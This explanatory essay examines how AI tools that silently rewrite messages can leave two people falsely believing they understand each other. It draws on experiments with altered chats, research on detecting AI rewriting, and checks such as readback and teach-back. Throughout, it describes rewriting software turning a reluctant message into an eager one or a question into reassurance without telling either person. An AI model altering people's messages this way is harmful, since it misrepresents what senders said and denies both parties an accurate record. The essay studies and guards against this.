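Galantucci and Roberts present their results as evidence against the view that conversation is mainly the faithful transmission of information. Clark's theory fits the results better, since it requires only understanding that is good enough for the purpose, and two strangers filling 15 minutes don't need much. But if a stranger's messages can meet that standard, two people who believe they understand each other may have checked very little. The results also weaken Stalnaker's argument that mismatches tend to correct themselves because people give so many clues to them, since some participants in these chats missed very plain clues.

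### Questions and laughter that nobody typed

Other experiments used chat software that alters messages less crudely. In Healey, Purver and colleagues' *Experimenting with Clarification in Dialogue* (2003), 28 students chatted in pairs who already knew each other, making this the closest of these experiments to a chat between friends. The software picked a word from a student's message and sent it back as a question that seemed to come from the friend, copying the friend's typing speed and use of capitals. One student wrote about relatives coming to visit, received "relatives?", and explained that they were aunts and uncles. The software answered "ah", and the friend saw none of this.

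It sent 215 such questions, and none of the students reported any suspicion when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Half the questions got no answer. Students responded to 56% of the questions about a word that had just come up for the first time, but only 43% of those about a word already in use, so they seem to have ignored some questions on purpose. An intermediary that leaves questions alone may therefore be less safe than it seems, because Ben's "Do you actually want to?" may reach Ann unaltered and still get no reply.

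In the first of four experiments in Mills, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues' *Influencing laughter with AI-mediated communication*, 134 students in anonymous pairs compared inkblots by text. In half the pairs, the software added "haha" to random messages, so each student received about 21 laughs that nobody had typed. The researchers later told these students about the manipulation and asked them to point out the altered messages. None identified the fake laughter, but two said that their partner laughed too much and that they had ignored it. These two had noticed the software's effect and attributed it to their partner. Similarly, Ben might well find "I'd love to host!" unlike Ann and conclude that she was in an unusually good mood.

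Unrecognized changes can still affect what people do. In the third experiment, the software added "haha" to the reply after a student had laughed. Students who received these replies laughed less, in an estimated 7.3% of their messages compared with 10.9% in ordinary chats.

Removing laughter is closer to what a tone filter does. In the fourth experiment, the software deleted every "haha" with no measurable effect, although an analysis of only 27 pairs could have missed a modest one. The remaining words often conveyed the joke anyway. In one chat about whom to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon, one student laughed and the other laughed back, though neither could see the other's "haha". Mills and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liebman and Gergle in which software removed emoticons, exclamation marks and words in capitals without the senders' knowledge. People's use of these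 normally affected the affinity between partners, but not when the software removed them.

The laughter and clarification experiments support Mills and Healey's claim that participants don't detect such changes, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews afterwards. Interviews are weaker evidence than paid guesses, since someone with a vague suspicion may not bother to mention it.

### Do people ask more when they know a machine is involved?

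Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that people check less carefully when they know that software has produced the words, at least in conversations with a chatbot. They studied 108 conversations with Cleverbot, an older program whose answers often had little to do with the question. Some people read its answers on a screen. Others sat opposite a person who wore a hidden earpiece and spoke the answers aloud. In both setups, the researchers told some people that a chatbot was supplying the words and let the rest assume that a person was.

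Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, gives the detailed results. Knowing about the chatbot cut the odds that someone would query a remark by 41%, and reading from a screen cut them by 32%. Suppose that a person who thought she was talking to a human would query 20 of every 100 remarks:

- Her odds of querying a remark are 20 / 80 = 0.25.
- If she knows that it is a chatbot, they fall to 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.15.
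- She would then query about 13 remarks in 100.

People don't question some strange messages. One person was discussing books when Cleverbot said, "I don't speak German, but my grandfather is German." The person replied "Okay cool" and offered to read a book together. When people did ask what Cleverbot meant and got more nonsense, they usually carried on with the conversation.

Abbaschian's suggestion that disclosure may discourage repair is based on this experiment. But there is little point in asking Cleverbot what it meant, and on average it cleared up only about 22% of the remarks that people queried. Ben can ask Ann, who did mean something by her message. If he knows that software edits her messages, he may attribute an odd phrase to the software and read on, or he may ask what she originally wrote. The effect of the screen applies more readily to rewritten messages, because so much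 rewriting takes place in text.

### From nonsense to fluent rewriting

The experiments on crossed and fake messages were small and used students, mostly strangers to each other, with only a few dollars at stake. People arranging custody of a child or a hospital discharge may well read more carefully. Galantucci and Roberts mention pilots and air traffic controllers, who use strict protocols because conveying information exactly takes so much effort.

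The alterations were also far more obvious than a language model's would be. "I'd love to host!" fits the conversation, so a judge who read only Ben's transcript would find nothing wrong with it. If a third to a half of people miss a message that makes no sense, more should miss one that does. Roberts and colleagues cite the Moses illusion in support. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah. They miss the wrong name because it is close to the right one. That more people would miss a fluent rewrite is still an inference, because none of these experiments tested how many people notice one in a live conversation.

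Newer research has tested whether readers can recognize such rewriting. In an experiment by Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 214 regular LinkedIn users each read four posts by strangers. One was an original from before 2020, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model had revised the other three. Asked which posts a human had written without AI, participants answered correctly 49% of the time. When in doubt, they assumed that a person had written the text.

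One prompt told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent, although the supposed author had never had the idea. But more detailed prompts made the revisions easier to spot, even when the prompt told the model not to sound like AI.

Other studies have found similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written self-presentations, such as dating and professional profiles, and were right 50–52% of the time. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People may do poorly partly because of the signs they rely on. Students surveyed for *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) gave conflicting descriptions of AI writing, including extremely formal, full of grammatical errors, punchy, and long-winded.

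But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away. As more people use these tools, more may learn to recognize AI-written text.

All these readers knew they were looking for AI, which someone opening a text message usually isn't. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people who read messages without any mention of AI showed no skepticism towards the senders. Their impressions were practically the same as those of readers who knew the sender had written the message without help. Readers who were certain the sender had used AI were much more critical, so people did care about AI use, but it hadn't occurred to those who weren't told about it.

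### Would a friend notice?

Ben knows how Ann writes, which gives him an advantage over someone reading a stranger's LinkedIn post, but a rewrite could remove what he would recognize. Malik and Awan (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Erased You*, using software that identifies authors by their style. The software matched 81.5% of blog posts to the correct writer out of 50, but only 15% after a small language model had rewritten the posts to be clear and professional. For workplace emails by 20 people, the figure fell from about 71% to 19%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google had a similar effect. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect, but rewrites done with an instruction to preserve the author's voice still removed most of what the software had relied on.

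Giving the software more rewritten messages didn't help much either. With eight original posts by the same blogger, it always picked the right writer out of 20, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about 50%.

Malik and Awan stress that they measured what a program can recognize, and they call for studies with human readers. Ben's task is also different. He can see Ann's name above the message, so he doesn't have to work out who wrote it and only has to notice that it doesn't sound like her. The loss of her style might alert him, particularly if she usually writes in lower case with three dots and now sends two balanced sentences, but only if he remembers how she used to write. If she has used the same assistant for as long as he has known her, he will recognize the assistant's style as hers.

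## How can two people test what they really share?

Suppose Ann wonders whether Ben knows how reluctant she was to host, and she asks him through the same software that rewrites their messages. She types "You do know I'd rather not?", the software delivers "Just checking you're happy with the plan!", and Ben answers "Of course!" Ann is now more confident that Ben knows, though he doesn't. Asking again would not help, because the software would rewrite those messages too.

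In ordinary conversation, saying "yes" or carrying on is enough to end such a chain of confirmations. But a system that smooths replies may deliver "yes" or "lovely" whatever the other person typed, so Ann can't safely stop at that reply. She needs a check whose result would look wrong to her if the software had changed it.

### Which checks are hardest to distort?

The table ranks six checks from easiest to hardest to distort. The ranking applies to software that alters messages to improve their tone, style or language, like the products described earlier. Software built to deceive people could defeat more of these checks.

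| Check | Example | What would have to happen for Ann to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | "Got it" | Almost nothing, since these words fit any message |
| Fitting reply | "Great, your place then" | The reply stays on the subject |
| Paraphrase | "So you'll host, but only if nobody else can" | The software turns Ben's mistaken summary into a correct one |
| Verbatim repetition | "Forty-nine Skipton Place" | The software restores the exact words Ann typed |
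| Observable joint result | Both arrive at the same place at noon | They arrive by luck, or the misunderstanding concerns something else |
| Comparison outside the channel | They put their two phones side by side | The software also controls what they see or hear there |

Clark and Schaefer ranked a fitting reply as weaker evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement like "uh huh" or "got it". Their ranking was for signs that reach the speaker unaltered. If software may have produced the sign, acknowledgements belong at the bottom, because a fitting reply at least has to fit what the speaker said.

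"Got it" is poor evidence that someone has understood, even when no software is involved. I.M. Matters (2013), a publication for doctors of internal medicine, reports on a study of recently discharged hospital patients. The patients generally rated their preparation for going home well. But among those whose records showed a follow-up appointment, only 43.9% could recall the details when researchers phoned. The researchers concluded that asking patients whether they understood is not a good way to find out.

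Verbatim repetition works because only one answer is right. In a directory-enquiry call that Clark and Brennan quote, the operator says "It's Cambridge 12345", the caller says "12345", and the operator confirms it. If two people agree beforehand to repeat numbers like this and software shortens the repetition to "Thanks, noted", the speaker will notice that the number is missing, so the shortened message can no longer hide a mistake.

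Operators made numbers of seven or more digits easier to repeat by dividing them into groups. Callers also used hints to clarify names, as when a man called Persian-Omo explained that it was "Persian like the carpet" and "Omo like the detergent". Such hints are useful when software may alter a name, because the recipient can notice that the name and the hint don't match.

But repetition shows only that the listener got the words, and with translation it may not even show that. If the software always turns "monk" into "priest" for Ben and "priest" back into "monk" for Ann, his repetition will look perfect to her even though he has never seen her word. Repetition is most useful for digits and for names that people spell out.

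A paraphrase is a better test of meaning, but Ann has no exact wording to compare it with. She can get an answer that is harder to distort by asking Ben what he would do. For example, she could ask, "What would you say if Carla offered to host instead?" If Ben thinks Ann is keen, he will say he'd turn Carla down. To hide the misunderstanding, the software would have to reverse his decision, which is a much bigger change than softening his tone.

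Joint results are harder still to distort. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses them to assess how well a person and an AI system work together on a puzzle. The paper treats successful coordination as evidence of common ground because a language model can repeat its partner's words, or settle on the same descriptions, without sharing a plan. It also cites research in which seeing the work often helped partners more than seeing each other's faces. For Ann and Ben, a calendar entry that both can open may therefore be a better check than another friendly message.

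However, results often come too late, and they test plans better than feelings. Ann can host, the guests can arrive on time and the evening can go well without Ben ever learning that she would rather not have hosted.

The best check is to compare the messages outside the channel that rewrites them. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two men arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If one gets no reply, he may phone the other. Ann can also phone, as long as the call doesn't go through a translator or a tone filter.

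### How much do people catch by repeating things back?

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes, a practice known as readback. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied recordings from ten American control towers. Controllers gave 8,444 substantive messages, and pilots made errors in 19 of their readbacks. The controllers noticed 12 of these errors and missed 7, or 37%.

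With so few errors, the true share that controllers miss could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths. An earlier study cited by Cardosi found that controllers guiding planes near airports corrected only half of the errors. Still, errors were so rare in the tower recordings that only about one message in 1,200 led to an error the controller missed. Four of the 19 errors were mix-ups between left and right runways of the same number, so a single wrong word can matter a great deal.

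People also leave things out when they repeat a message. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analyzed 51 hours of talk between air traffic controllers and pilots flying between airports. The pilots left something out of about 67% of their responses, and gave a wrong or transposed item in another 4%. Wrong items were more common when a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. The researchers advised controllers to cover no more than three topics at a time, repeat unfamiliar place names, and spell them out if necessary.

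Two friends using a chat app have less training and no rulebook, so they will probably leave out more. Their one advantage is that they can reread a message as slowly as they like.

In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) borrowed read-back from aviation for urgent test results that hospitals give by phone. A related method, teach-back, is more useful for checking meaning. The patient explains the instructions in their own words, and the nurse or doctor corrects any mistake and checks again. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), also recommends teach-back to interpreters for catching meaning lost between languages.

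The early evidence for teach-back looked very good. The systematic review *Teach-back* found the method effective in 19 of 20 studies. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*, 12 of 105 patients who had routine care after treatment for a torn aorta failed to master what the nurses taught them, compared with 4 of 105 whose nurses used teach-back.

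Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) are more cautious in a newer review, *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, which covers nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. They found moderate-certainty evidence that programs with teach-back help parents give children the right dose of medicine, but only low- or very low-certainty evidence for other benefits. Many of the programs also included aids such as pictures or a standard syringe, so the trials can't show how much teach-back contributed by itself.

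Teach-back can make people feel better informed without measurably improving what they know. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, stroke patients who had teach-back reported a better understanding of their medication a week later than other patients did, but their knowledge of new or changed medicines was not significantly better. This was a feasibility study, so it may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to judge Ben's paraphrase by its content rather than by how reassured he and Ann feel afterwards.

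The bigger problem may be that people seldom check. For *Closing the loop* (2003), researchers recorded 38 doctors talking to patients with diabetes who had trouble understanding health information. The doctors introduced 124 new concepts but checked the patient's understanding or recall of just 15 (12%). Patients whose doctors checked were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but those doctors may have differed in other ways.

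### Measuring understanding from both sides

These checks deal with one message at a time. Researchers can use the coorientation method to find out how well two people understand each other's views on a subject, by asking both people the same questions separately. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing, with Herbert Phillipson and A. R. Lee, published a version for couples in 1966. Jack McLeod and Steven Chaffee adapted the approach for communication research in 1973.

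Each person privately answers three questions about a statement. What is my view? What do I think my partner's view is? What do I think my partner believes my view to be? Researchers then compare the answers:

- **Agreement** is how close the two people's own views are.
- **Perceived agreement** is how close a person's own view is to their guess at the partner's view.
- **Accuracy** is how close that guess is to the partner's actual view.

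Suppose Ann and Ben each rate the statement "Ann should host the dinner every month" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The invented figures below show three possible results.

| | False common ground | Real disagreement | False disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann's guess at Ben's view | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann's guess at what Ben thinks her view is | 2 | 2 | 3 |
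| Ben's view | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben's guess at Ann's view | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben's guess at what Ann thinks his view is | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance between their views | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance that Ann perceives | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance that Ben perceives | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error in Ann's guess about Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Error in Ben's guess about Ann | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In the first two columns, Ann and Ben are equally far apart, so asking only for their own views would give the same result in both cases. With false common ground, Ann thinks they agree completely and Ben thinks they nearly do, but both guesses are far off. With real disagreement, each knows exactly what the other wants, so they can start looking for another host. With false disagreement, they hold the same view, but each thinks the other feels strongly about it. This can happen when software makes mild opinions sound extreme.

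The third question measures whether people feel understood. In all three cases, Ann thinks Ben knows her real view, so she feels fully understood. She is right only in the case of real disagreement. If she had answered 5 in the first column, she would have known that Ben thought she was keen, and she could have corrected him.

The method works less well when people assume their partner thinks as they do. If Ann always gives her own view as her guess about Ben, she will look perceptive whenever they agree. Researchers therefore need statements the partners disagree on as well as ones they agree on. Two people may also use the scale differently, so a gap of one point means little.

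Ann and Ben could answer the same questions about a single message, as long as they don't send their answers through the software they are testing.

### What could designers change?

The most thorough option is to show both people the original beside the rewrite. Ann would see "I'd love to host!" under her own words, and Ben would know that she had seen it. But this takes longer to read, and it defeats the purpose of a tool that hides abuse. It also helps little with translation when the recipient can't read the original. Even when both people can see both versions, they may interpret them differently. Poelitz and colleagues make a similar point about shared visual information, which doesn't produce common ground unless people understand it the same way.

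An app could save people time by highlighting only the changes that matter, such as a dropped "might" or a "try to" that has become a promise. But people in Belem and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain, so no set of marks will suit everyone. People would also learn to ignore the marks if there were too many.

Some changes in commitment barely show in the wording, so there is little to mark. Abbaschian imagines one government's AI assistant sending a question to a defense ministry, whose own assistant mistakes it for an order. The two can look almost the same in official letters. An app could ask the sender to label such a message as a question, a request or an order, though this would add a step.

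Locking names and numbers takes less work. The software copies them exactly and a simple program compares the two texts, so this check doesn't depend on another model's judgment. Promises are harder to lock. In "I'll try to be there by six", locking "six" would preserve the time but still let the software remove "try to". Locking the whole promise would prevent this, but the system would have to recognize promises, and locked phrases might sound odd in polished text. A translator can't lock words, though it could lock digits and keep using the same translation for each agreed name.

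With back-translation, the software translates the message into the recipient's language and then back for the sender to read. It can catch gross errors, but a matching result is only weak evidence that the translation is good. Suppose Ann writes that she is "under the weather". A word-for-word translation into Spanish would confuse the reader, but translating it back word for word gives "under the weather" again. A good translation may come back in different words and worry her for no reason. Using a separate system to translate the message back should help, because it is less likely to undo the first system's mistakes, but it also adds a delay to every message.

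Letting either person question the other directly would protect repair. Ben could press a button that sends Ann "Do you actually want to host?" exactly as he typed it and marks it as unedited. People could also use this feature to send abuse, so an app for separated parents might limit it to a few fixed questions, such as "What time did you write?" A direct question may also go unanswered, as many of the software's questions did in the chats between friends.

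Labels such as "edited with AI" take the least effort but also reveal the least. Information that a message had been polished did little to help Chen and Chen's reader model recover the original tone, and labels can make people treat an honest message as weaker evidence of the sender's character. Labels are useful mainly because they give people a reason to call each other.

### Can software detect the mismatch?

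Software can do the comparing when it has a correct answer to check against. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked on a system to find readback errors that controllers leave uncorrected, which are one cause of planes entering runways when they shouldn't. Such a system can compare the pilot's words with the controller's instruction.

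Ordinary conversation rarely provides such a standard. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tried to detect mismatches in what teammates believed while they worked together in a video game. Twenty pairs looked for targets from a tower. One partner had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, and the other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. A language model tracked what each partner seemed to believe and counted four kinds of mismatch:

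- a contradiction, in which one partner believes something and the other believes the opposite
- an omission, in which one partner lacks something that the other knows
- a false belief, which conflicts with the known facts
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or contradicts

The model found 1,447 mismatches, most of them omissions, or about 18 in each eight-minute level (one every 27 seconds). A chat app that raised an alert for each one would be too disruptive to use. Many of the mismatches would also be harmless, because the game gave the partners different information from the start and they didn't need to share all of it.

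A pair's average mismatch count in the first three levels predicted its count in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some pairs have more mismatches than others throughout. To check that the counts mattered, they compared the scores of two teams, though two teams are far too few to show that the detector works. The team with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19. The other scored 5, and its members were at one point unsure whether they were looking at the same water tower.

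Hidden rewriting would create another problem for such a detector, which would need both Ann's and Ben's transcripts. One transcript was enough for the pairs in the game because they heard each other's own words.

Rewriting software has both versions of each message, so it could compare them before sending and show Ann the prompt, "Your message sounded reluctant. Should Ben know that?" This seems the most promising use of automatic detection, because she can answer before any misunderstanding begins. But a model that dropped her hesitation may also fail to flag it as important, and the models in Liu and colleagues' tests often mistook mild views for strong ones. A second model might do this check better. People can also help, since outside judges recognized most of the crossed chats from the transcripts, but few friends will want a stranger reading their messages.

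### A check that two people can do today

Ann and Ben don't have to wait for better apps. When something matters enough, they can check it themselves:

1. Meet, or make a call that no translation or voice software alters. Tell each other which tools you use on your messages.
2. Before looking at the chat, each write down what you think you agreed, how strongly you feel about it, and how strongly you think the other person feels. Use a scale from 1 to 5 if it helps.
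3. Swap notes. Look for wrong guesses as well as disagreements.
4. Put the two phones side by side and compare the messages, including the times at which they arrived. Open any hidden originals.
5. Repeat names, numbers and dates aloud, and spell anything unusual. For everything else, say in your own words what you will do and what would change your mind.
6. Write down the agreement and the reasons for it somewhere that both of you can see and no software rewrites.

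The reasons for a decision are worth writing down because people often take less care over them than over the decision itself. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people planned the layout of a bank together. A shared written record improved their memory of the arguments for their plan but not of the plan itself, perhaps because they had made sure to agree on the plan even without the record. People who record only who is hosting leave out things like Ann's reluctance.

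If the two phones show the same words, the software hasn't changed the text, and any misunderstanding comes from how Ann and Ben read it. If the words differ, Ann and Ben still need to work out whether the difference affected what either believed or did.

The procedure takes perhaps 15 minutes, so nobody will use it for every message. It makes sense for messages about money, medicine or childcare, or for a quarrel that neither person can explain. Friends who share no language will need a bilingual person to compare the two texts.

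It also requires both people to cooperate. A parent who uses an app to avoid an abusive former partner shouldn't have to sit down with that person and compare phones. A mediator or lawyer could compare the two sets of messages for them, if the app has kept the originals.
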